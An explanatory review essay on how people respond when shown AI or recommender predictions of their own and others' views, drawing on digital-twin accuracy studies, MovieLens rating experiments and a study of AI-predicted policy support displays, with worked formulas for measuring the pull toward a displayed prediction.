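# What happens when people are shown AI predictions of their own and others' policy views

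## AI predictions of policy views and the question accuracy tests leave open

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate what someone thinks about a policy from other facts about that person. A model can guess whether a woman supports a higher minimum wage from her age, education and party, or from the transcript of an interview with her. Polling companies are interested because human respondents are slow and expensive to reach. Researchers in digital democracy are interested too, because nobody has time to vote on hundreds of proposals, and some hope software agents could fill in the missing votes.

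Most studies of AI predictions of policy views only compare the predictions with people's real answers, without showing them to participants. A *displayed prediction* is one that a participant sees, for example a line on a screen reading "you would probably support this". Displaying a prediction raises questions that have little to do with its accuracy, such as whether people believe it, resent it, or report a different opinion afterwards.

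### From a profile to a score

Inputs range from a few demographic facts to hours of conversation. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults and compared five kinds of input: demographics, a short self-description, survey answers, the transcript of a two-hour interview, and survey answers plus transcript. A model that is given data about one person and told to answer as that person would is called a *digital twin*. The term overstates the likeness, since no set of inputs captures a whole person. Every twin is therefore what *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls a "lossy representation".

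Most systems put the data in the prompt without changing the model. Researchers can also fine-tune a model, training it further on other people's profiles and answers. The prompt instructs the model either to answer as the person or to predict how a described person would respond. Wang (2026) tried both in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*. The output may be a yes or no, a choice between two proposals, a point on a survey scale, or an agreement score from 0 to 100.

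Park and colleagues identify at least two ways a model can get a survey answer from an interview transcript. Sometimes the participant mentioned the answer in passing, and the model retrieves it. In other cases the model has to infer it. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For the remaining half, the model presumably relies on general associations between kinds of people and kinds of opinion.

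*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt behind a working display. An invented case can illustrate its steps. Marta is 46, rents a flat in a mid-sized city and drives to her job as a care assistant. In an interview, she mentions that her mother takes the bus to dialysis and counts out coins for the fare. She also complains about the price of parking at work. The proposal is "The city should make buses free and pay for it with higher parking fees."

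The prompt gives the model Marta's whole transcript and the proposal. The model then writes up to 100 words of reasoning, followed by a predicted agreement level from 0 (total disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement) and a confidence score on the same scale. The reasoning comes first because models tend to predict better that way. Suppose the model writes that her mother's fares count in favour of the proposal and Marta's own parking costs count against it, then gives an agreement level of 68 and a confidence score of 60. The screen shows Marta's avatar 68% of the way along a line from no support to full support.

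Fulay and colleagues checked such predictions by counting anything above 50 as support and comparing it with each person's vote on a six-point scale, where 4 or higher meant support. If Marta's prediction is 68% and she votes 3, the model was wrong about her. Across three real proposals on work and hiring, the predictions were on the correct side 82% of the time. The average error was 17 points after the researchers put votes and predictions on the same scale. An error of that size would mean Marta's actual support could be as low as 51, which is close to indifference, or as high as 85. The 68% is a predicted degree of agreement, but a viewer could well mistake it for the chance that she votes yes.

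### Whose view appears on the screen

A prediction shown to Marta about her own views is an *own-view prediction*. She can compare it with her opinion if she has one. If she has never thought about a proposal, she may see the model's prediction before she has formed a view. The interface that Fulay and colleagues built includes a "Disagree with prediction?" control for people who think the model's prediction of their view is wrong.

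Marta may instead see a prediction about another person. In *Agora* (2026), a system by Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, users write a policy draft and see interviewees' avatars spread out along a line by predicted support. Marta can only judge whether such a prediction seems plausible from what she knows of the person, because she can't check it against her own opinion.

A group's predicted view is usually an average or a spread of answers. Designers can average many individual predictions or predict the group's answers directly. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model on published survey results to predict how the answers of a group such as women under 30 differ from the national result. A group figure also shows the viewer what is popular, which can sway people whether or not the figure came from AI. Predictions about another person and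 predictions about a group are both *others'-view predictions*.

Accuracy in one kind of display is weak evidence of accuracy in another. A predicted group average can be nearly right even when the predictions for many individuals are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

### Four reactions that can come apart

People who believe a prediction is accurate are judging one number. Trust in the system is broader, because it means being willing to rely on the system's output or to accept a process that uses it. *Reactance* is the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened, which here would mean acting against the prediction or wanting to. The remaining outcome is a change in *stated stance*, the position a person reports on a policy question, which may differ from their private view. When the stated stance moves toward the prediction, the change is called *assimilation*.

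Marta's case shows why these need separate measurements. If her own answer is already 70 and she sees a prediction of 68, she will probably believe it, and her stance will hardly move because it nearly matches the prediction. If her answer is 40, she may call the 68 wrong and still answer 50 the next time she is asked. Any formula for a prediction's effect on someone's stance therefore has to account for how far from the prediction that person started. Marta might also find the prediction correct and dislike it for that reason, then vote no to show that a machine cannot predict her. And she could trust the system's predictions about the city as a whole while rejecting its prediction about her.

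*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) gave participants made-up predictions about their personal behaviour, and participants generally found them convincing. They rated the supposed AI predictions 0.66 points more valid than astrological ones on a seven-point scale. The predictions concerned behaviour, not policy, but the result is a reason not to treat people's belief that a prediction is accurate as evidence that it is.

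People can also like a system without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither kind changed what they did when money was at stake. The study measured the adviser's trustworthiness and participants' reactance with separate questionnaires. People who saw the opinion display of Fulay and colleagues trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and reported somewhat more change in their own views, but their answers before and after showed no clear change in policy support. The display also included recorded voices and life stories, so the predictions may have contributed little to the gain in trust.

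### How accurate the predictions are

An early benchmark used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, during which 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) fine-tuned several models on the choices of half the volunteers, then predicted the other half's choices from their demographics and self-described ideology. Four models, including Llama-2 and GPT-3.5, predicted the volunteer's choice in 69 to 76% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more accurate for liberals and for people with a college education.

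Random guessing is a weak baseline for predicting policy views, because party alone predicts a good deal. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, presents a later version of the study that compares the models with a "bundle rule", which predicts that people always choose the proposals of the candidate on their own side. The models tended to be more accurate than this rule, so their predictions reflected more than the party line. But they were based on demographic profiles, so two volunteers with the same profile would get the same prediction.

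Digital twins should do better because they start from what the individual has said. Researchers usually test them by withholding some of a person's answers from the model. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) does this with a Dutch panel whose members answer surveys year after year. It builds each persona from answers given before 2023 and checks it against the same person's later answers.

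*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of twins so far. The researchers built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on both the people and their twins. They defined accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, with distance measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, barely above the 0.746 for predictions from demographics alone. Random answers averaged 0.629.

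The correlation between twins' and people's answers, which measures how well the twins capture differences between people, averaged about 0.20 and was lower in politics. Predictions can be equally accurate but differ in correlation. If two people with similar demographics rate something 2 and 4 out of 7, demographic predictions might put both at 3, while their twins might answer 3 and 5. Both sets of predictions are off by one point for each person, but only the twins put the two people in the right order. The twins in the study had a somewhat higher correlation than the demographic predictions, which had a correlation of 0.145, but their answers were still closer to those predictions than to the real people's answers. If Marta saw such a twin's prediction of her own view, she would mostly learn about people like her.

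Newer results are better, at least for familiar questions. In the current version of their study, Park and colleagues use Claude Opus 5.5 and score its predictions by exact match on 150 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

| Basis of the prediction | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
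| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% |
| Survey answers and transcript | 72.8% |
| Survey answers and transcript, with an open model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The same person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People change some of their answers when asked again two weeks later, so a perfect score is not a sensible target. Twins with both kinds of input also matched their own person more often (73%) than they matched a generic simulation with no personal data (64%). Peng and colleagues found the reverse, so this result partly addresses their criticism. Model quality probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since performance stayed modest when Peng's team tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions may matter more. Peng's team tested its twins on new studies, with subjects as varied as hiring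 algorithms and luxury consumption, whereas Park's twins answered standard survey items after a long conversation about the person's life and views.

The similarity between what people were asked and what the model had to predict also helps to explain the 82% and the correlation of 0.72 that Fulay and colleagues report. Their interviewer had asked people how they felt about companies favouring local applicants, and the model then predicted their view of a proposal that companies should favour domestic applicants. Much of that task is closer to summarising than to forecasting.

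The accuracy of AI predictions about groups depends a lot on how often pollsters have already asked the question. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) created 1,000 artificial Americans from census records and had GPT-5.4 estimate their answers to 16 questions. The average error was 6.6 percentage points, with errors of about 2 points on approval of President Trump and 12.8 on awareness of recent events in Venezuela. Within party groups the error was 10 to 14 points, because the model's estimates for both Democrats and Republicans were too close to an even split. Morris, Leff and Enns work with Verasight, which sells surveys of people and so has an interest in this result. But Wang, who sells no such surveys, found a comparable gap in accuracy between averages and individuals across 30 European countries. Two small open models predicted country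 averages moderately well, but their predictions of individuals were almost worthless.

Two studies from autumn 2026 differ on how well models predict which way groups lean. Imam, whose company sells the system in question, reports that it got the direction right for 84% of group differences on surveys of a kind it had trained on, about level with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), simulated Korean citizens answered eight policy questions and matched the real direction in only 49 of 110 comparisons. Their answers also missed the real survey results by about 30 points. Much of the disagreement probably arises because Imam's models were given the national result and had only to estimate a group's departure from it, while the Korean personas were not given that result. Imam also left out differences small enough to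 be sampling noise, but noise does not explain the Korean result. Where the real gap between groups exceeded five points, the personas reversed it 19 times and matched it 14 times.

Jang and colleagues also tested whether simulated citizens change their minds the way real ones do. In 2017 a South Korean citizens' panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each of six models, the researchers built 498 agents from real respondents' records and had them debate in groups of six. Before anyone received information, 57% of the real panellists who took a side wanted to resume construction, compared with 29% to 89% of the agents, depending on the model. Support for resuming barely changed during the real panel's three-day session, from 59.3% to 59.2%, but the simulated debates ended with a majority for halting construction in all six models. Agents that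 never saw one another's arguments finished within nine points of those that did, so much of the apparent persuasion occurred even without an exchange of arguments.

### Predictions nobody sees

In all of these accuracy tests except the one by Fulay and colleagues, participants answer, the model predicts their answers, and participants never see the prediction. This is the right design for measuring accuracy, because seeing a prediction first could change people's answers. Some might move toward it, which would make a poor prediction look accurate, and others might move away from it, which would make a good prediction look inaccurate.

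The same design also provides no evidence of how people react to predictions. We cannot learn from an accuracy score, however high, whether Marta, at 40, would stay there after seeing a 68, or whether a wrong number would move her more than a right one. Fulay and colleagues note that most work "tests accuracy alone, not responses to predictions in deployment". They showed people predictions and interviewed some of them about it, but they did not isolate the effect of seeing a prediction. Isolating it requires a *hidden-prediction control*, a comparison group whose views the model predicts without showing them the predictions. Researchers can then compare people who started equally far from their predictions but differed in whether they saw them.

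## Predicted film ratings and how to measure the effect of showing a prediction

Websites were showing people predictions of their own opinions long before language models could predict policy views. A research lab at the University of Minnesota runs MovieLens, a non-commercial film site. Members rate films they have seen, currently from half a star to five, and the software compares their ratings with other members' to predict how they would rate films they haven't seen. The site displays this own-view prediction next to the film. Researchers studying such predictions worked out how to separate the effect of a displayed number from everything else that changes an answer.

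### Altered predictions on MovieLens

In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) tested whether the displayed prediction changes the rating a member then enters. In one experiment, members re-rated films. Some saw a "prediction" that was really their own earlier rating, either unchanged or moved up or down by one point. In another experiment, members rated films for the first time. Some saw a prediction that the researchers had skewed upward or downward, and a control group saw the system's real prediction.

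Members repeated their earlier rating about 60% of the time, and more often when the screen showed them that rating (summarized in Sami, 2009, *Explanations and Interface Variations*). When the displayed number was off by a point, ratings tended to move toward it. *Good ratings gone bad* (Innovations Report) describes some members switching from a negative rating to a positive one, or the reverse. First-time ratings also leaned toward the displayed number, whether or not the researchers had skewed it.

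Members were less satisfied with the system when its predictions had been altered to be inaccurate, which suggests that they sensed something was wrong, though not necessarily that they could pick out the altered numbers. Their ratings still moved toward the false predictions, so a designer can't count on people's dissatisfaction to keep inaccurate predictions from influencing their answers.

The control group for first-time ratings saw accurate predictions, so the comparison measures the effect of skewing a prediction but provides little evidence about the effect of showing one at all.

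### A formula for the pull

Film ratings and policy views use different scales, so comparing effects requires a common measure. Let y0 be the answer a person would give without seeing a prediction, p the displayed prediction, and y1 the answer the person gives after seeing it. Then:

y1 = y0 + w(p − y0) + error

The weight w measures how far people move from their own answer toward the prediction, as a share of the distance between the two. At w = 0 they ignore the prediction, and at w = 1 they adopt it. Any value above 0 is assimilation. A value below 0 is defiance, where people move away from the prediction, perhaps because of reactance. The error term covers everything else that makes answers vary from one occasion to the next.

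Suppose Marta's own answer on free buses is 40, the screen shows 68, and w is 0.3. She moves 0.3 of the 28-point gap and answers about 48.

Nobody can observe y0 for a person who has already seen the prediction. But if each person is randomly shown one of two numbers, the two groups have the same y0 on average, so it cancels when we compare their answers. The pull is then the difference between the groups' average answers divided by the difference between the numbers they saw.

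### Television episodes and jokes

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues did this in three laboratory experiments with paid participants, reported in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013). They had published detailed figures in 2011 in *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems*.

In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom that none of them had seen before. Most groups were shown a made-up prediction of their own rating, either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. Among people who saw the number before the episode, those shown 4.5 gave an average rating of 3.48, and those shown 1.5 gave an average of 2.78. Dividing this difference of 0.70 by the 3 points between the displayed numbers gives a pull of 0.23.

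A control group that saw no number rated the episode 3.22 on average. Compared with this group, people who saw the low number gave significantly lower ratings, but people who saw the high number did not give significantly higher ones. The researchers treated this as an asymmetry to explain. The formula accounts for most of the asymmetry. The control average is 1.72 points from the low number but only 1.28 from the high one, so an equal pull toward each would lower ratings more than it would raise them. Dividing each shift by its distance gives 0.26 for the low number and 0.20 for the high one.

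Other participants saw the number only after the episode had finished, and the effect was about as large. The researchers infer that the number influences people when they decide what rating to give, rather than changing how they experience the show. With about 30 people per group, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference between the two timings. If their inference is right, though, showing someone a prediction could change their stated position on a policy without changing how they privately feel about it.

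Two more groups read that the system was "in its early stages of development" and that its prediction was tentative. The difference between the high and low groups fell to 0.25 points and was no longer significant, and the 2013 article concludes that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems. The evidence for this is weak. The difference shrank by 0.45 points, but the published averages and standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.35 for that change, so it could be due to chance.

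The second experiment used real predictions. For each of 197 participants, a recommender picked a television show they had not seen and predicted their rating. One group saw no prediction, one saw the real prediction, one saw it raised by 1.5 points, and one saw it lowered by 1.5 points. Since participants watched different shows, the researchers subtracted the real prediction from each rating. The difference averaged +0.40 for people who saw the raised prediction, −0.12 for those who saw the lowered one, +0.13 for those who saw the real one, and +0.14 for those who saw none.

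The formula leads us to expect little difference between those last two averages, even when the pull is strong. If the real prediction is about right on average, some people start above it and others below, and their movements toward it cancel out. Comparing only the two averages can therefore miss the effect of showing a real prediction on individuals.

In the third experiment, 61 people each rated 50 jokes, then rated 40 more with predictions displayed. The researchers had altered 30 of those predictions by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points in either direction. Ratings shifted by 0.35 points for every point of alteration, with no sign that the effect weakened for larger alterations. The correlation between each person's ratings and the alterations averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. With so few jokes per person, someone who ignored the predictions entirely could score −0.27 by chance, so the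 negative values need not mean that anyone deliberately rated against the predictions.

| What participants rated | Numbers compared | Difference in ratings | Pull (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, number shown before viewing | 1.5 and 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, number shown after viewing | 1.5 and 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Sitcom, "early stages" wording | 1.5 and 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Various shows, real prediction altered | 1.5 below and above | 0.52 | 0.17 |
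| Jokes, real prediction altered | 0.5 to 1.5 below and above | 0.35 per point | 0.35 |

The form of the display matters too. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), by much of the same team, compared ways of showing a predicted rating. In one experiment, participants saw the prediction for a joke either as a score out of five or as a position on a graphic scale from "hate it" to "love it". The graphic version biased their ratings less, according to Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game*. An avatar 68% of the way along a line resembles the graphic version, so it may influence Marta less than the number 68 would.

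### Accuracy that the display creates

Suppose a model's predictions miss people's answers by 20 points on average. If people see the predictions before answering and w is 0.3, each person's answer moves 30% of the way toward the prediction, and the average error falls to 14 points even though the model is no better. If their answers moved away from the predictions by the same amount, the average error would rise to 26 points.

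Showing a prediction can also change scores that count only whether the prediction is on the correct side. If Marta would answer 45 on her own, a prediction of 68 is on the wrong side of 50. Seeing it would move her answer to about 52, and the prediction would count as correct. Designers who add that answer to her profile would then base the next prediction partly on the effect of the last one. Publishing a forecast of group opinion can likewise change that opinion.

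The fall from 20 to 14 assumes that people's answers contain no random error, and in practice the gain may be much smaller. Published figures from Adomavicius and colleagues' last two experiments allow a rough check. For television shows, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the real prediction and the rating was 0.95 points when no prediction was shown and 0.97 when one was. For jokes, showing a prediction reduced the distance from 1.07 to 0.99, or about 8%, although the measured pull was 0.35.

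One likely reason is random variation in ratings, which showing a number doesn't necessarily reduce. The formula may also be partly wrong, since a high number might raise everyone's rating by a similar amount, even for people who were already above it. Randomising the number shows how much answers move with it, but researchers also need to know each person's initial opinion to tell whether people give correspondingly less weight to that opinion.

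### Why asking before and after is not enough

One way to measure the effect is to ask for people's opinions, show them the prediction and ask again, using the first answer in place of y0, but this can show assimilation where there is none. Many policy studies can easily ask twice, since people can give an opinion on free buses at any time, whereas nobody can rate an episode before watching it.

Suppose Marta's neighbour Tomas usually answers 60, but on a bad day he says 50. The model, which draws on everything else he has said, predicts 62. He sees the prediction, and the next time he is asked, he says 60. He appears to have moved 10 of the 12 points from his first answer to the prediction, a pull of 0.83, but he would have said 60 without seeing it.

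An unusually low or high answer tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. It looks like assimilation because a reasonably good prediction lies near the person's usual answer, and their next answer is likely to fall there too. Real answers vary enough for this to matter. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked at MovieLens members who had rated the same film twice, typically about three years apart. The two ratings were identical only 49% of the time.

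The size of the illusion is easy to work out. Let s be the standard deviation of a person's answers around their usual one, and d the standard deviation of the predictions around that same usual answer. If the two kinds of error are unrelated and nobody sees a prediction, a before-and-after comparison will still show an average pull of:

s² / (s² + d²)

With s = 10 and d = 20, the false pull is 0.2, about the size of the real effects in the television experiments. It rises to 0.5 if a better model lowers d to 10, and to 1 if the model is perfect. People who were never shown the predictions will therefore seem to follow them more strongly as the model improves.

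A control group whose predictions stay hidden removes the illusion, if people are randomly assigned to the groups. Bad days are then equally common in both groups, so regression to the mean affects both equally. If w is 0.3, people like Tomas answer 60 on average in the hidden group and 60.6 in the group that sees the prediction. Showing the prediction moves them by 0.6 points, but a before-and-after comparison would attribute more than 10 points to it.

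Researchers can estimate the pull across the whole sample in the same way. With s = 10, d = 20 and a true pull of 0.3, the apparent pull is 0.20 in the hidden group and 0.44 in the group that saw the prediction. The difference, 0.24, is a little low because a first answer is an imperfect measure of y0. Dividing it by 0.8, which is 1 minus the hidden group's apparent pull, recovers the true 0.3.

The hidden control measures the effect of displaying the model's real prediction, which is what a designer needs to know. It doesn't show whether the particular number matters, because seeing any prediction might make people think harder about the question and answer differently. Randomising the number settles this, but researchers then have to show some people false predictions of their views, and people may respond differently to a number that seems implausible. The four groups in the television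 experiment combine both designs. A policy version with an added opinion question at the start could separate all of these effects.

A study can also randomise within each person. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) did this in a field experiment on MovieLens, randomly choosing which films the site recommended to a member. A policy study could predict Marta's view on 20 proposals and show her a random 10 of the predictions. Each person then serves as their own comparison, so the study needs fewer people. However, seeing predictions about some proposals might change how she answers on the others.

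### When moving toward a prediction is a mistake

A positive pull is not necessarily a bias, because a member's expectation of a film should move toward the prediction if the recommender has information the member lacks. Whether members should follow the prediction depends on whether the recommender's forecasts are better than their own.

Chen and colleagues tested this on the MovieLens homepage from March 2023 to May 2024 by asking members to guess how they would rate films they said they hadn't seen. Of the 26,020 guesses, 551 qualified for the main comparison because the member rated the film at least a day after guessing.

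Members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for three forecasting models that the researchers built. The guesses were off by 0.61 stars on average, and MovieLens's predictions were off by 0.84. Copying the site's predictions can't explain the members' greater accuracy, because their guesses matched those predictions, rounded to the nearest half star, hardly more often than expected by chance.

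The sample is selective, since people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like. Members later rated about 10% of the films they had guessed they would give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had guessed they would give one star. The members' lead remained after reweighting to correct for this, but it disappeared for older films with very many ratings, where the recommenders did as well or slightly better.

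When the researchers combined the forecasts statistically, one of their own recommenders received about as much weight as the member's guess, so members would have guessed more accurately by moving toward it. The prediction that MovieLens displayed received slightly negative weight when combined with the other two. It was also half a star too high on average. If its pull was 0.35, as in the joke experiment, that error would have raised members' expectations by about 0.17 stars.

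People may have a similar advantage over models that predict their policy views. Marta knows about her mother's bus fares whether or not they came up in the interview, and a digital twin that mostly reproduces the opinions of people like her adds little. But researchers can check a guess about a film against the person's later rating, and they usually have no such test for an opinion about bus fares. If Marta moves from 40 to 48, she may have noticed a consideration she overlooked, or she may just have moved toward the prediction. Asking for her reasons, or repeating the question weeks later without showing the prediction, would give some indication of which.

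### From films to policies

The experimental designs carry over to policy views with little change, but the size of the pull may not. On a scale from 0 to 100, a w between 0.17 and 0.35 would mean that a prediction 20 points away from someone's own answer moves that answer by 3 to 7 points. This range is a reasonable starting guess for a proposal Marta has never considered, such as a new parking fee, because she is as little attached to her answer as the participants were to their rating of a sitcom.

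Many policy questions differ from these rating tasks because people have already taken a position on them. Participants in the television and joke experiments had first seen the item minutes earlier and had no previous answer to defend. Members in the MovieLens re-rating experiment had rated the films before and still changed their ratings, but a star rating is easy to forget and nobody expects people to keep it consistent. Someone who has argued for a higher minimum wage at family dinners for years will probably stay closer to that position than those members did to their old ratings.

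Political identity could move people's answers toward a prediction or away from it. A prediction that someone opposes immigration places them in a political camp, whereas a prediction that they will dislike a joke implies little about them. People who are proud to belong to that camp may accept the prediction, and others may answer differently to avoid the label. The average effect could then be close to zero even if many individuals changed their answers, so researchers would need to estimate w separately for people with different political attachments.

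Moral convictions give people another reason to disregard the prediction. A prediction based on thousands of similar viewers' ratings is useful evidence if Marta is unsure whether she would enjoy a film. But if she thinks the death penalty is wrong, a model's estimate that she would support it gives her no reason to think it is right. She might still use such an estimate to work out what she believes when her principles conflict.

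The other big uncertainty is how long the effect lasts. Sharma and Cosley (2013), in *Do Social Explanations Work?*, think the shift in the 2003 study was probably short-lived, because people in the rating experiments answered while the number was on the screen or soon after seeing it. In their own study, 237 people saw unfamiliar musicians together with information about who liked them, such as the name of a close friend. This had a small effect on how willing participants said they were to try the music. When 175 of them returned about five days later and listened to some of it, the effect had not carried over to their ratings. But the displays concerned other people's tastes, and the two sessions measured different things, first whether people wanted to hear the music and then whether they liked it.

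In the field experiment by Aridor and colleagues, by contrast, recommendations changed what members expected of films they hadn't seen, and those expectations helped explain which films they later watched. The equivalent for policy views would be to show Marta a prediction and compare her vote on the bus proposal some weeks later with the votes of people whose predictions stayed hidden.

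## Showing predicted agreement with a group's decision

No study has yet run that test, but Fulay and colleagues came close by showing predictions of policy support to people who had just voted. They were mainly interested in *losers' consent*, the acceptance of a decision by people who wanted a different one. Elections depend on it because the losing side has to live with the result without having changed its mind. The researchers wanted to know whether people accept a defeat more readily after seeing where others stand and hearing about their lives.

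### What participants did and saw

The study had 181 participants, all US residents recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Ninety of them first spent about 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer, which spoke its questions aloud and asked follow-ups. It asked about their upbringing, an important relationship and their work, then about the minimum wage, race and gender in hiring, and foreign job applicants.

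About a week later, these people returned to vote on three proposals, and another 91 participants took part only in this session. The proposals were to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, to use race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and to have companies strongly prioritise domestic applicants. Everyone voted on a six-point scale and wrote down their reasons. Then 86 people explored the display before learning the result, while the other 95 went straight to the result.

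The display showed interviewees as avatars on a plot. Their horizontal position showed the support that GPT-4.1 had predicted from their interviews, and their vertical position showed how relevant their experiences were to the proposal. A dashed line marked the average predicted support. Participants had to open the profiles of three people, one each with low, medium and high predicted support. Each profile contained a short biography, interview excerpts and recordings of the person's voice.

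Only the 42 people who both took the interview and saw the display could have seen an own-view prediction. Their avatar appeared in blue, and they could open their own profile to see what others would see. The other 44 people who saw the display had not been interviewed, so the model had no basis for predicting their views, and they saw only others'-view predictions. Of the 95 people who saw no predictions, 48 had taken the interview and 47 had not.

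The predictions of participants' own views probably contained few surprises, since the interviewer had already asked them about all three policies. Participants saw the predictions after the vote, so the predictions could not influence it. They could not vote again, although several later said they would have liked to.

### A crowd chosen to disagree

The announced result always went against the participant's vote. Suppose Marta votes for the $30 minimum wage and Tomas votes against it. Marta would see a crowd whose predicted support averages about 41%, then read that the proposal failed. Tomas would see a crowd averaging about 63%, then read that the proposal passed.

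The researchers produced these crowds by choosing which interviewees to show, without altering anyone's predicted support. They worried that participants would lose trust in the system if, for example, someone passionately defended a higher minimum wage in a recording but appeared near the opposing end of the line. An optimisation procedure weighted the interviewees as equally as possible while moving the average toward 25 for participants who had voted yes and 75 for those who had voted no. The researchers then sampled profiles using these weights. Opinions were too lopsided for the average to reach either target, but it always fell on the intended side of 50.

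Any trust that participants gained was therefore in a staged result. The comparison groups received staged results too, so the experiment can still measure the effect of the display. But it also shows how a display can make a biased selection of people seem credible. One participant had suspected that the vote percentages were fake, then concluded from "hearing myself" that the profiles were genuine. The profiles were genuine, but the crowd did not represent everyone the researchers had interviewed.

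### Effects on acceptance and on views of other people

Fulay and colleagues combined the survey questions into 18 outcomes and estimated the display's effect on each, in standard deviations. Their main figures are for people who had not taken the interview. To get the effect for interviewed people, we add a term that measures how the display's effect changes when someone has also taken the interview. For trust, the main figure is 0.71 and this term is −0.53, so the effect for interviewed people is 0.18. The table gives the effect for interviewed people on every outcome.

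| Outcome | Effect of display without interview | Effect of display with interview |
|---|---|---|
| Understood how the decisions were made | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Trusted the votes and the process | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Willing to abide by the decisions | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Felt heard | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Learned about other participants | 1.42 | 1.07 |
| Felt connected to them | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Considered them rational | 0.58 | 0.51 |
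| Respected them | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Saw themselves as close to the others | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Could take others' perspectives | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Saw things in common with others | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Respected differing political views in general | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Curious about other participants | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Willing to interact with them | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Felt they had learned about the topics | 0.93 | 0.21 |
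| Said their own views had changed | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Certain of their own views | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| Supported the policies | 0.10 | −0.06 |

Among people who had not been interviewed, the display had no clear effect on curiosity, willingness to interact, certainty or policy support. The effects on willingness to abide by the decision, feeling heard and self-reported change were borderline, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.08. The researchers did not correct for testing 18 outcomes. With a correction, the largest effects would still be statistically significant, but these three would not be.

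The gain in trust of 0.71 therefore comes from people who saw no prediction of their own views. Among people who did see one, the gain was 0.18. The published intervals imply a standard error of about the same size, so the true effect could easily be zero. If seeing their own predicted position made people trust a decision more, we would expect a larger gain among those who saw it.

This doesn't mean that showing people predictions of their own views reduces trust. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the people who were interviewed had invested more in the process and so reacted worse when the decision went against them. The researchers also recruited the interviewed people for two sessions and the others for one, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

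The evidence is weakest on compliance, which is central to losers' consent. Among participants who had no interview, those who saw the display agreed more strongly that they would abide by these particular decisions, by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale. The difference was only 0.14 points on whether they would still adhere to decisions they disagreed with. The researchers found no clear effect on any of the five compliance questions after correcting for multiple comparisons. The decisions also had no consequences, so participants gave up nothing by agreeing to abide by them.

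The interview did more than the display to make people feel heard. Among people who did not see the display, those who took the interview rated their agreement that they "felt heard" almost two points higher on a seven-point scale. The display alone raised that rating by only 0.11 points, though it raised people's sense that their input was valuable by 0.98 points. The interview also made people feel that they had learned more about the topics, even though the interviewer only asked questions. It had no clear effect on trust.

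### Policy support before and after

The researchers surveyed people about the three policies at the beginning and again at the end. In the group without an interview, the display raised average support by an estimated 0.10 standard deviations (90% interval −0.07 to 0.28), after adjusting for initial support. The researchers conclude that people's positions did not change.

The average opinion can't show whether people moved toward the crowd, because the researchers chose crowds that disagreed with each participant. Suppose Marta starts at 6 on a seven-point scale and Tomas at 2. She sees a crowd that opposes the proposal and moves down to 5, while he sees one that supports it and moves up to 3. Both have moved a point toward their crowds, but their average is still 4. When supporters and opponents are about equally common, even a strong shift toward the crowd could leave the average unchanged.

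Even with an adjustment for initial support, the analysis estimates a single shift toward or away from support for everyone, so the problem remains. The researchers would need to estimate the shift separately for supporters and opponents, or count movement toward the displayed crowd as positive for both. The existing data should allow either approach, since the researchers know how each person voted and which way that person's crowd leaned.

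The borderline rise in self-reported change fits this possibility, because shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out when people report only whether their views changed. But people may also report change because they like to describe themselves as open-minded after listening to others. One participant who saw the display said in an interview that they would have changed some answers, though "not dramatically".

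The experiment provides even less evidence about predictions of people's own views. Only 42 people saw these, and each saw three, one per proposal, for a total of 126. If the average accuracy of 82% held for this group, only about 23 of those predictions disagreed with the person's vote, so most gave people little reason to change their answers.

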